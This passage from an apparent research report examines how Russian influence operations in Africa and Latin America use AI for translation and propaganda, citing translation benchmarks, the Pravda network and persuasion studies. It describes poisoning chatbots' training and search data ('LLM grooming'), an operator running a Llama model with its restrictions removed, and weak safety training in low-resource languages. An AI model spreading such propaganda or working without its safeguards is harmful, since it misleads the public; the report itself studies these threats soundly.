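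Writing for the public is harder. Before language models, operators could pay a local journalist or run a Russian text through translation software and accept the mistakes. Language models are clearly better than that software. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares several of them with NLLB-200, a translation system that Meta released in 2022, in up to 40 languages. An OpenAI model judged the translations without knowing which system had produced each one, and it preferred the language models' versions in roughly 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the model tested. Most of the models tested were also OpenAI's, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

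Answering replies takes speed and familiarity with slang, and Prigozhin's networks hired local people to do it. Rybar's user had ChatGPT write comments, but only in Russian, English and Spanish. No published case shows a Russian operator using an AI model to hold conversations in an African language.

AI can now replace the presenter in speech and video, and the operators of Stop News replaced theirs with an AI-generated newsreader speaking French. Speech matters most where people rarely read their own language. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) recruited seven speakers of Fongbe, a language of Benin, through academic networks. On a five-point scale, the speakers rated their own speaking at 4.57 on average and their writing at 2.00. Few people would be comfortable reading even a flawless article in Fongbe, while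 a convincing voice could reach many more. The usual translation tests cover only text, so they don't show how good such a voice would be.

### How well models translate

The broadest recent test is *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 53 models and 29 languages besides English. Each model translates 100 English sentences into each language. Then, in a separate request and without seeing the original, it translates its own version back into English. Three other models compare the two English texts and score how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. This method doesn't require people qualified to judge languages such as Quechua or Tigrinya, who are scarce. As a check, three professional linguists scored 300 of the pairs, and their average scores correlated well with the models' (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

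The published results cover the 50 hardest sentences and use a scale from 0 to 1. The average model scored 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.30 for the same sentences in Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes. Those scores equal about 4.6 and 2.2 on the judges' original scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means a minor loss of detail and 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

An operator can choose a better model than the average one, however. The best one tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, scored 0.64 for Quechua, or about 3.6 on the judges' scale. That is much better than the average model's score in Quechua, but still well below the average model's score in Portuguese.

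The gap mostly follows the amount of training text in each language. Spanish and French each make up more than 4.6% of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and Portuguese makes up 2.5%. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, makes up 0.003%. Arabic makes up only 0.65%, but the large AI companies have invested in it specifically. The gap is also shrinking. Between the oldest and newest models in the test, the average score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while high-resource languages had little room to improve. Newer models have come out since the August 2026 test, so the best scores today are probably higher.

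A good score doesn't guarantee that a translation would pass as local writing, since a stiff or bookish sentence can keep its meaning when translated back into English. Models also lost the most meaning in sentences that relied on irony, hints or shared cultural knowledge, all of which propaganda uses. In one sample sentence, the writer accuses a man of lying while formally denying it, and a translation can easily preserve only the denial.

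An operator who doesn't know the language also can't fully trust a model to proofread. In a separate task, Burkert and colleagues gave the models sentences that linguists had chosen to fool them. The average model caught only 44% of the grammatical errors, though models did much better on ordinary mistakes.

#### African languages

M-GATE doesn't include Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Bambara. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) give the best overview for three of these in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. They compiled results for somewhat older models and found that the languages of Africa had the lowest average scores among eight world regions. Adjovi and colleagues asked people who knew Hausa to rate three commercial models' translations of 50 sentences, and did the same for Fongbe.

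The table gives the results by language. They come from different tests, so only scores from the same test can be compared directly.

| Language | Translation result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.89 out of 1 for the average model | Burkert and colleagues |
| French | 0.87 for the average model | Burkert and colleagues |
| Spanish and Arabic | In the high-resource group, which averages about 0.85 on recent models | Burkert and colleagues |
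| Guarani (Paraguay) | 0.31 for the average model, 0.74 for the best | Burkert and colleagues |
| Quechua (Andes) | 0.30 for the average model, 0.64 for the best | Burkert and colleagues |
| Swahili | Clearly the best of 14 African languages with Google's Gemini 2.0 | Azime and colleagues |
| Amharic | Much weaker in translation than in recognising a text's topic, where it came close to English | Azime and colleagues |
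| Bambara | OpenAI's GPT-4o often failed to answer in the language or switched to English | Azime and colleagues |
| Hausa | 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 from human raters | Adjovi and colleagues |
| Fongbe | 1.0 to 2.2 out of 5 from human raters | Adjovi and colleagues |

The differences within Africa are as important as the gap between Africa and Europe. The same three models produced good Hausa and nearly useless Fongbe, although both are West African languages. Hausa has 58 million speakers and a much larger presence online. The Bambara result comes from a model released in 2024, so current models may do better.

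For many languages, nobody knows how good AI translations are. *Nsanku* (2026) tests 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages and notes that the major benchmarks cover at most one of them, Twi. Automatic scores can also mislead. They ranked Claude first for Hausa, but human raters preferred GPT-4o Mini.

#### The cost of hiding

An operator who wants to keep prompts away from an AI company can run an open-weight model, but these models have done worst in the languages where operators most need help. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested leading open models by translating texts through chains of languages and back into English. Scores fell from above 88 out of 100 on chains of high-resource languages to below 50 on low-resource ones. Translators generally consider a text fit for use at 80 or above. A chain of several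 languages is a harsher test than a single translation, and newer open models have since appeared.

Small open models, which run on cheap hardware, do worse still. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports an error score of 14.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in low-resource languages of Southeast Asia, against 3.5 for the best commercial models. Adjovi and colleagues tested another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in Hausa and Fongbe. Its automatic scores were so poor that they didn't ask anyone to rate its translations.

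### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, whose sites automatically copy pro-Kremlin material, publishes in more languages than the other covert operations investigators have described in the two regions. VIGINUM exposed the wider system, which it called Portal Kombat, in February 2024. According to Re: Russia, an analysis website, VIGINUM found that TigerWeb, a web company in occupied Crimea, administers the system.

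The network began in Europe and then spread quickly. VIGINUM first listed five Pravda domains, all aimed at European countries. By June 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted 59 domains and subdomains, a small number of them aimed at Africa and the Asia-Pacific. By 2025 the total had reached 182, according to Re: Russia, which takes its breakdown from NewsGuard:

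- 40 sites publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions.
- About 70 target European countries in their own languages.
- About 30 target Africa, the Pacific, the Middle East, North America, the Caucasus and Asia.
- The rest cover themes such as NATO or Donald Trump.

The 30 sites outside Europe make up about 16% of the network. Africa's share must be smaller, but the breakdown doesn't give it separately. Latin America isn't listed, though the network has a Spanish domain that people in Mexico or Peru can read as easily as people in Spain. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* maps the operation across more than 110 countries and regions, but not all of them necessarily have a site in their own language.

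Estimates of the network's output vary. The most quoted figure is 3.6 million articles a year, which *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives as the number published in 2024 alone. It may be a projection, because Re: Russia equates it with 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.7 million a year. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* puts the total for all years at 5,089,708 by 8 August 2025. ISD's *Link by link* gives a later total of more than 5.8 million articles through 87 sites since 2014. Site counts differ partly because researchers draw the network's boundaries differently and don't all count subdomains the same way.

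By any of these counts, the network publishes far more than a small staff could translate by hand. But according to Myth Detector, most of its articles are in English, so the long list of languages makes its output look more evenly spread than it is.

The translations are often poor. Hajdu, a director at the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, describes "clumsy machine translation" in the opinion piece *Russia’s Information War on Your Feed and Your AI*. The American Sunlight Project also found translation errors, along with menus and scrolling that barely work. DFRLab says the network has used AI tools but doesn't specify which. Software that copies Telegram posts and translates them automatically could do most of what the network does, and such software existed before ChatGPT.

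The network can get one story into many languages. DFRLab reported in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that in early February 2026 more than twenty of the network's sites claimed, without evidence, that President Zelensky had told the Belgian prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". DFRLab also reported a separate case that September, in which coordinated accounts and sites spread a fabricated claim about Europe and Armenian tomatoes in eighteen languages within 29 hours. Neither story was about Africa or Latin America.

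### CopyCop's site in Swahili

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) provides the best evidence that a covert Russian network has used AI to publish in an African language. Recorded Future, an American security company, uses the name CopyCop for the network that VIGINUM calls Storm-1516. The company says John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network's websites with support from Russia's military intelligence service (the GRU) and a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

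Recorded Future found a Swahili site called Habari Afrika ("Africa News"). It was one of nine subdomains of Truefact, an invented fact-checking organisation whose sites went up on 1 July 2025. Others were named after Mexico, Spain, Turkey and Ukraine. The company says CopyCop had never published in Swahili, Turkish or Ukrainian before, and sees the sites as an example of how language models help a network reach new audiences.

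Truefact's Swahili site was a very small part of the expansion and looks more like a trial than a campaign. CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, including at least 141 posing as French media and 94 aimed at Germany. Recorded Future doesn't say how many articles Habari Afrika published, whether anyone read them or how good the Swahili was. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still used "The World Times", the sample title from their website template, which suggests that little effort went into them.

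The company also found that CopyCop was probably generating its articles on its own servers, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with its restrictions removed. The model is small and slightly older than the one that did so badly in *DeepSEA*. Swahili has more training text than many low-resource languages, so the articles may have been readable, but the choice of model gives no reason to expect them to be good.

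There doesn't seem to be a newer count of CopyCop's Swahili output. DFRLab investigated the network again in July 2026, but that investigation was about elections in Armenia.

### Latin America and Africa compared

Russian state media already published in Spanish and Portuguese, so the Russian state had little need for AI to overcome a language barrier in most of Latin America. A small contractor without a Spanish department gains more from AI. The operators of Dark Clark used ChatGPT to translate and edit, which saved them time and money on work a translator could have done.

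Indigenous languages are the exception. Guarani has about 6 million speakers, and Peru's 2017 census counted 3.8 million people whose mother tongue was a form of Quechua. The best models can now produce usable but flawed text in both. No published case shows a Russian operation trying to use AI to write in either language, and even Dark Clark's forged letters to Peruvian schools used official Spanish.

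The language barrier was highest in Africa. Four languages that AI handles well (French, English, Portuguese and Arabic) give access to governments, national newspapers and many people in the cities. The known AI-assisted operations mostly used these languages, with No Bell in English and Stop News in French. Propaganda also reaches French speakers without AI. DFRLab described a YouTube channel based in Morocco that gives sanctioned Kremlin propagandists a platform in French.

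AI could make the most difference in Swahili and Hausa. Each has tens of millions of speakers, and a model can now write either well enough that an operator in St Petersburg might not need a native speaker. Apart from Habari Afrika, though, there is little sign that Russian operators have used AI this way. They may not think it worthwhile, because the officials and editors they most want to influence often work in French or English.

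An operator who wants to sound local in Bambara or Fongbe still needs local people, such as presenters at a partner radio station. So AI has helped most in languages where Russia already had broadcasters or could easily hire translators.

### Weaker defences in the same languages

A shortage of text in a language makes it harder for propagandists to use AI in that language, but it also makes safeguards harder to build. Azime and colleagues point out that most research on training models to refuse harmful requests has concentrated on English. Developers often translate English training and test material into other languages, so a bad translation results in a bad safety test. A model that reliably refuses to write incitement in English may be less reliable in Bambara.

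This probably matters little to the Russian operators described so far. They wrote most of their prompts in Russian or English, where safety training is stronger, and asked for ordinary articles, translations and summaries that a model has no obvious reason to refuse. CopyCop avoided refusals by running altered models.

Moderation is a more serious weakness. Social media companies use software and people to find posts that break their rules, and both need to understand the language. A model that struggles to write simple Fongbe is unlikely to detect a veiled threat in that language. Burkert and colleagues raise a related concern about moderation outside English, because models tend to accept text as correct when they should flag a problem.

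Fact-checkers face a similar shortage. Most respondents to a questionnaire by Azime and colleagues had trouble finding online material in their own African languages, and they described translation tools as scarce or poor. A fact-checker working in such a language has fewer sources to search and is less likely to find that someone has already debunked a claim. Better models would help here too, since a model that can write passable Hausa for an operator can also help a moderator or journalist read it.

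Weak monitoring may also help explain why investigators have found so few AI-assisted operations in African languages. But native speakers can easily spot crude translation, and an operation with a large audience would be hard to hide from all of them.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some researchers think the Pravda network publishes propaganda mainly so that language models will learn from it, a tactic the American Sunlight Project calls "LLM grooming". If the tactic works, the operators don't need good Swahili or many readers, because chatbots will repeat the network's claims in whatever language the user speaks.

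The evidence that the sites are meant to shape chatbots' answers is indirect. They have few visitors and are unpleasant to use, but automated programs can easily copy them. DFRLab says this is "almost certainly" the aim. But a contractor paid per article might build much the same sites, and no leaked instructions have settled the question.

A chatbot may find propaganda while searching the web for an answer, or its developer may have included it in the text used to train the model.

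#### Web searches

There is good evidence that chatbots pick up Russian claims when they search. In an earlier test, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims, each in three ways, producing 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.6% of them and refuted it in 48.2%, according to Re: Russia. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda site. One of the three versions of each question asked for information to support the false claim, so the test was harsher than ordinary use.

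The most detailed test from 2026 is the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large on "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

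Those percentages apply to questions chosen because reliable sources were missing, so they don't measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general. The answers also varied. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes answered that it had found no evidence.

The researchers then stopped Claude from using 191 known sites. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and after the block they appeared for only one. But Claude agreed with the disputed claim about as often as before (10 and 13 of 34 answers in the two conditions). The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result suggests that blocking a list of sites may not be enough when the same claim is available elsewhere.

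#### Training data

The evidence that Pravda has changed what models learn is weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Many developers use this archive, but the finding doesn't show that any particular developer kept the pages. They are also a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages a month.

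DFRLab also tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had memorised Russian propaganda. When given the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. It could not do the same with articles from a Doppelganger site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not run a proper test on Pravda because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

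Developers can also remove the material from training data. The team behind TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, filtered out the Pravda network's domains before training. New domains can get past such a filter until someone adds them to it.

Neither body of evidence includes much about Africa or Latin America. DFRLab expects propaganda to have more effect in languages with less training text, because there is less other material to outweigh it. That is plausible, but *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of another 2026 study, suggests that state media in training data mainly affects answers in that state's own language. For Russian state media, that would be Russian rather than Hausa or Spanish. Asking chatbots the same questions in Hausa, Swahili, Spanish and English would help show which effect is stronger.

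## Whether AI tailors propaganda to each audience

Russian propagandists tailored their messages to different regions and groups long before they had language models, and people chose the themes in the cases where the evidence shows who did. AI helps write the messages and may also help choose the themes, but the published cases from Africa and Latin America contain only hints of the latter. None shows Russian operators there tailoring messages to individual readers. The relevant experiments all come from Britain and the United States, and most suggest that operators would gain little from tailoring messages this way.

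### Translation, rewriting and personalisation

Suppose an operator wants people to believe that Western aid to Ukraine comes at their expense. The operator could translate one article into Spanish and Hausa, which only requires knowing the languages. Rewriting it for particular groups, as a story about fertiliser prices for Kenyan farmers and another about fuel shortages for Bolivian lorry drivers, requires understanding each country. To personalise it, the operator could send one teacher in Cochabamba a message about her own school, but this also requires data about her and a way to reach her separately, such as a private chat or a narrowly targeted advertisement.

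Kolga's words cover translation and rewriting. "Different audiences" most naturally means countries and groups, and he doesn't mention individuals. He adds that AI helps with language barriers and presence in Africa and Latin America, which could be true of translation alone. The head of MI6 did speak of personalised manipulation, but she was talking about Europe.

The closest parallel to Kolga's first sentence is in a working draft on Russian influence from the National Endowment for Democracy (2026), an American foundation that Congress funds. Writing about European elections, the foundation says that Russian operations "increasingly use AI tools to tailor messaging to local contexts and younger audiences". On the Global South, it describes state media with around 60 bureaus worldwide, which plant stories through content-sharing agreements with local and regional outlets. Under such an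 agreement, a local editor who knows what readers care about can do much of the tailoring.

### How Russian messages differ by region

Much of the message is the same everywhere. Russian officials present their country as a civilisational pole in a multipolar world, according to *Russia's Narratives, BRICS Strategies and Economic Engagement with the Global South* (2025). In September 2022 Vladimir Putin accused the West of trying to preserve a neo-colonial system and credited his country with leading the anti-colonial movement of the twentieth century. But the villain and the local grievance change from place to place. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a report on this regional variation, Casey Michel's *New voices, old friends*.

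Pro-Russian propaganda in Africa often casts the former colonial power as the villain. Luc Michel, a pro-Russian activist from Belgium, ran websites that posed as local news organisations in countries including Chad, Equatorial Guinea and the Central African Republic. According to research reported in GBH's *A pro-Russian social media campaign is trying to influence politics in Africa* (2023), he used pan-Africanism and anti-colonial feeling to argue that African countries should move away from Europe and towards Russia. His Russosphere network appeared in mid-2021 and gained more than 65,000 followers and subscribers. Because Michel is a Belgian sympathiser, the case is better evidence of how well the theme suits the region than of what planners in Moscow ordered. It also shows that the theme was in use before ChatGPT.

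Fake local authors also came before ChatGPT. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, and Code for Africa exposed 44 Russian-linked ghost reporters and fake experts whose work had appeared in African news outlets since 2021, according to Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*. A reader in Nairobi may trust an article more if its author appears to be an African reporter or an independent expert, even if the text would be much the same elsewhere.

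In Latin America, Russian propaganda more often casts the United States as the villain. A 2020 DFRLab analysis, cited by The Washington Times (2025), found that "EEUU", the Spanish abbreviation for the United States, was the most common keyword in subheadlines on RT's Spanish website. RT had more than 200 Spanish-speaking employees in Moscow, enough to choose themes for the region without AI. Soliz (2023), in *From Counter-Hegemonic Dialogue to Illiberal Understanding*, finds that Russia's dialogue with the region draws on the historical struggles of the Latin American left, including anti-Americanism and anti-colonialism.

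But Russia also has supporters on the Latin American far right. *Exporting Pro-Kremlin Disinformation* (2023), a report by the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, examines one such group, Nova Resistência, the Brazilian branch of New Resistance. The center calls New Resistance a "quasi-paramilitary neo-fascist organization" and says that a pro-Kremlin network formed it, inspired by the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin. The US government has an interest in exposing such groups, though Dugin's hostility to the liberal West is well known. If the center is right, pro-Russian propaganda in Brazil uses more than one message. It can denounce American imperialism to left-wing readers and liberal decadence to nationalists.

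The table compares examples from three African and two Latin American countries, including some from operations described earlier.

| Country | Local concern | Messenger | Who chose the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Resentment of former colonial powers | Luc Michel's imitation news sites | Apparently Michel himself |
| Kenya | Court cases involving British soldiers | Articles from the No Bell operation | Unknown. ChatGPT wrote text and a manager commented on drafts. |
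| South Africa | Supposed secret American aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town | The invented Dr Godsin, in Independent Media's newspapers | Unknown |
| Brazil | Nationalist hostility to the liberal West | Nova Resistência | Activists inspired by Dugin |
| Bolivia | Fear of losing water during protests | A fake recording of a water company employee | Unknown, but the operators were exploiting protests already under way |

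In the AI-assisted cases, the published evidence mostly covers the writing rather than the choice of topic. For example, OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the No Bell operator asked ChatGPT which British scandal would anger Kenyans or a manager sent the topic with instructions to write it up.

The strongest hint that AI helped with planning is that Rybar's user wrote prompts about ways to inflame protests in Madagascar, which goes beyond translation. But a person had already picked the country and knew about the protests, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched Rybar's proposals. The same user also generated seven tweets with one prompt. This is not clear evidence of tailoring, because the different versions may only be meant to make several accounts look independent, without addressing different groups' concerns.

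AI could probably do more of this tailoring than the cases show. A current model with web search can summarise what people in Nairobi or La Paz are complaining about, at least where local media publish online. An operator who used an open-weight model for this would leave no records with an AI company. To show that AI had tailored the propaganda, investigators would need prompts in which the operator asked what would influence a particular group, and published material that used the answer.

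### The Doppelganger documents

Kolga's best evidence about Russian planning comes from the FBI's case against Doppelganger. He told Ukrinform that the presidential administration gave Russian agencies written instructions to monitor the information space of Western countries, find the subjects most likely to divide society, and then deepen those divisions with disinformation, deepfakes and other tools.

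The US Department of Justice published the papers in September 2024, along with an FBI affidavit, when it seized 32 web domains used in the campaign. Many of them are proposals and notes from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that works under the administration's supervision. The papers describe campaigns aimed mainly at the United States and Europe, so they can't show how Russia chooses its themes for Mali or Peru.

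They do show people tailoring messages to groups. One proposal, the "Good Old USA Project", named its target audiences, including residents of swing states, Americans of Hispanic descent, American Jews and video gamers. According to the affidavit, the firm was also monitoring a list of more than 2,800 influential social media users in 81 countries. Its monitoring therefore extended well beyond the West, but this doesn't show that it ran a campaign in each country.

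In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, Lyndell (2026) has since identified more of the people behind Doppelganger's European work: Foreign Ministry officials, Security Council staff and graduates of MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university. They could also call on political strategists and propagandists from Readovka, a pro-Kremlin outlet. MGIMO teaches foreign languages and regional politics, so its graduates may already know much of what a planner would otherwise have to ask an AI model.

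Kolga says that the strategy in the papers still applies, and that AI and other technologies increasingly reinforce it. The claim in one of the interview's subheadings is stronger: that AI helps Russia extend its disinformation campaigns to more places.

### The Carney meme

Kolga's Canadian example shows that tailoring propaganda to an audience can require little technology. The meme, which shows Mark Carney throwing money at President Zelensky while forests burn, spread in the run-up to a referendum on whether Alberta should leave Canada.

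Whoever made the picture had to know that Canada had suffered severe wildfires, that many people resented government spending, and that separatists in Alberta blamed Ottawa for their problems. Anyone who read Canadian newspapers would have known all this. Combining those complaints in one picture took some political sense, but it could have been done with basic photo-editing software.

The meme would mean little outside Canada. Peruvians reading a literal Spanish translation would not know who Carney was or why the trees were on fire, so somebody would have to replace the politician and the disaster with local ones. A language model can suggest replacements, and an image generator can make the new version in seconds. AI could help most at this stage, by letting a small team make versions for twenty countries instead of two.

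Kolga also says that Russia supports both sides of sensitive issues at the same time. This requires two contradictory messages, each convincing to its own side. An operator can use a model to write both in one session, but the Internet Research Agency's staff could already write such messages in 2016, when they organised opposing rallies in Houston.

### Leaked plans for using AI

In September 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published Siskind's (2026) analysis of leaked Russian documents, *Russia’s AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook*. Siskind argues that Russia, China and Iran share a playbook for corrupting Western elections. Journalists reported on leaked AI plans from two Russian organisations that summer, and at least one of the planned systems never worked.

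The SDA's plans became public in June. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes a proposal called Project 2026. Besides spreading fabricated stories on social media, the operators hoped to get their material into popular chatbots and search engines indirectly. Most of the documents don't carry the firm's logo, but European officials and researchers thought they were genuine because of their content and style.

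Screenshots in the leak showed a content management system with 42 websites. Bloomberg's reporters used historical domain records to confirm that all 42 had existed and that almost all were hosted at the same internet address in Russia. The websites were therefore more than a proposal, but their existence doesn't show that chatbots used them or that AI wrote their content.

The plan for chatbots also differs from tailoring. The operators would publish one version of a claim and hope that a chatbot repeated it. The chatbot might word the claim to suit each user, but the operators would not control how it did so. The document is still useful because it states an aim that researchers have had to infer for the Pravda network, though a different company runs that network.

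None of this planning seems to concern Africa or Latin America. *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates the planning file and describes its targets as Europe and Armenia. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, examined files from the firm, including reports on planned and completed missions. The files cover vandalism in France and Germany, attempts to spread pro-Russian messages through Western opinion leaders, and election interference.

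The other plan came from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It wanted an AI assistant that combined public media monitoring with restricted databases, so that officers could search for information about people and events. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the contractor failed to deliver a working system, though the plans alone might have given the impression that officers already had one. Such a tool could in principle have helped propagandists find out what divides a country, but it was meant for security officers.

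These failures fit Hanhijärvi's broader finding that Russia's AI ambitions exceed its capabilities. Hanhijärvi says China's domestic AI already lets China-linked operators personalise content for individual users, and expects Russia to lag behind. That research ended in September 2025, and commercial models have improved a great deal since. To personalise messages, a Russian operator needs only access to a good model, which can be foreign, and data about the people to be reached.

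Contractors may also put AI in their plans because it attracts clients. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studied the earlier Doppelganger leak, told Lawfare that fear of influence operations helped to sustain them in a feedback loop. A firm that promises its clients an AI system can benefit from that fear whether or not the system works. But people close to the Russian state do take the technology seriously. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes state-affiliated and state-aligned actors who share practical knowledge about AI but worry that Western countries dominate its development and could use it against Russia.

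### Whether personalised messages persuade better

The largest experiment on this question found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited almost 77,000 adults in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Some models received information about the participant or had training in how to personalise their arguments.

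On average, personalisation moved opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Other changes mattered more. Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions, such as telling the model to use many facts and a lot of evidence, made them up to 27% more persuasive. If those results hold for propaganda, an operator would gain more from telling a model to include a lot of evidence, whether true or false, than from collecting data about each reader.

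A smaller experiment points the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and a few other details. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

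An 81% rise in the odds can come from a modest shift on the agreement scale, so it isn't the same as an 81-point change in opinion. The figure also comes from a comparison with human opponents, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised models with unpersonalised ones. The British study is far larger, so its estimate of the benefit is more precise.

#### From conversations to posts

Both experiments tested conversations, but Russian operators mostly publish posts, articles and videos. In a conversation, the model can answer a participant's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested written messages of about 200 words and found the conversations roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive. Their participants had also agreed to pay attention, while someone who sees a post about Ukraine on Facebook may scroll past it.

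The small benefit from personalisation could also be larger or smaller in posts than in conversations. In a conversation, a model learns something about the person from each reply, so it can adapt its arguments even if it starts with no personal data. A post can't adapt this way, so personal data might help it more. But a post has room for fewer arguments, and a clumsy reference to the reader's age or job might look odd.

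In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people. Some received a message based on their own demographic and political details, while others received one written without that information. The personalised messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that personalisation made the messages more or less persuasive.

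Tailoring to groups may work better. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, tested existing political advertisements in the United States and used the results to predict which would work best on which people. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, this approach was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, though most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested. They found no additional benefit from using more than one characteristic, such as age or party, to choose the advertisement.

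This fits how Russian operators already work. An operator who writes about British soldiers for Kenyans has chosen a message by country, and may already have much of the benefit of tailoring. Adding each reader's age and occupation would take more data and might not make the article more persuasive. The American researchers also tested their advertisements before choosing between them. No published case shows Russian operators testing messages this way in Africa or Latin America, although Politology's opinion polls could have served a similar purpose.

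All the participants in these experiments lived in Britain or the United States. People in Bamako or Lima may have weaker opinions about the war in Ukraine than people in London, and weaker opinions are often easier to change. General and tailored messages might therefore both work better there, without tailoring having a larger advantage. In Mali, knowing a person's language, region or view of the military government might matter more than the details researchers collected from Americans. An experiment in Mali or Peru could compare a translated article, a version rewritten around a local dispute, and a version tailored to each participant's details.

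## How many people the operations reach and whether they are persuaded

Most of the AI-assisted Russian operations that investigators have found in Africa and Latin America had small audiences of their own, and there is little direct evidence that they changed many people's minds. Surveys don't show a broad swing towards Russia in either region since 2022. Mali is a striking exception, but Russia sent fighters there as well as propaganda.

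### Output, views, pick-up and persuasion

Figures about influence operations can measure how much the operators published, how many people saw it, whether independent media picked it up, or whether it changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour. An operation can score very high on one of these measures and near zero on the next.

Output is easier to count than reach or persuasion, and AI affects it most directly. The Pravda network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year on sites with few visitors. The widely quoted count of 80 Russian campaigns in Africa also measures output.

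Views show that material appeared on people's screens, but not whether it persuaded them. During the 2016 US election, about 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about what effect this had.

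Media pick-up matters because readers may trust a newspaper more than an unknown account, and the Breakout Scale mostly rates this kind of spread. But the outlets that carry a story are not always independent. More than half of the invented Dr Godsin's placements were on platforms associated with one South African company. In the Sahel it can be hard to tell which media are independent. A reporter from Niger told Peruchon and Layan that the Russians had bought journalists through the ruling junta.

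An operation can also change behaviour without reaching a large audience or persuading anyone. Some Peruvian schools held events honouring Stepan Bandera because Dark Clark's forged letter looked like an official order, which head teachers could follow without having any opinion of him. By contrast, the International Burke Institute published constantly but gained only a few hundred followers on Facebook and Instagram.

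### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

The closest study of AI's effect on a real Russian-linked operation concerns DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could compare the site's work before and after AI because its operators changed their method abruptly. Until September 2023 they copied articles, largely from RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with their own. From 20 September they used a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day carried a notice crediting OpenAI's GPT-3.

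Other leftover notes show that the operators asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government. They also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

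The articles also came to mix more topics. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate each topic's share of each article. They then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a topic's share. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the topics become more mixed. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, although Wack and colleagues describe it as almost doubling. Because this average measures the mixture within articles, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

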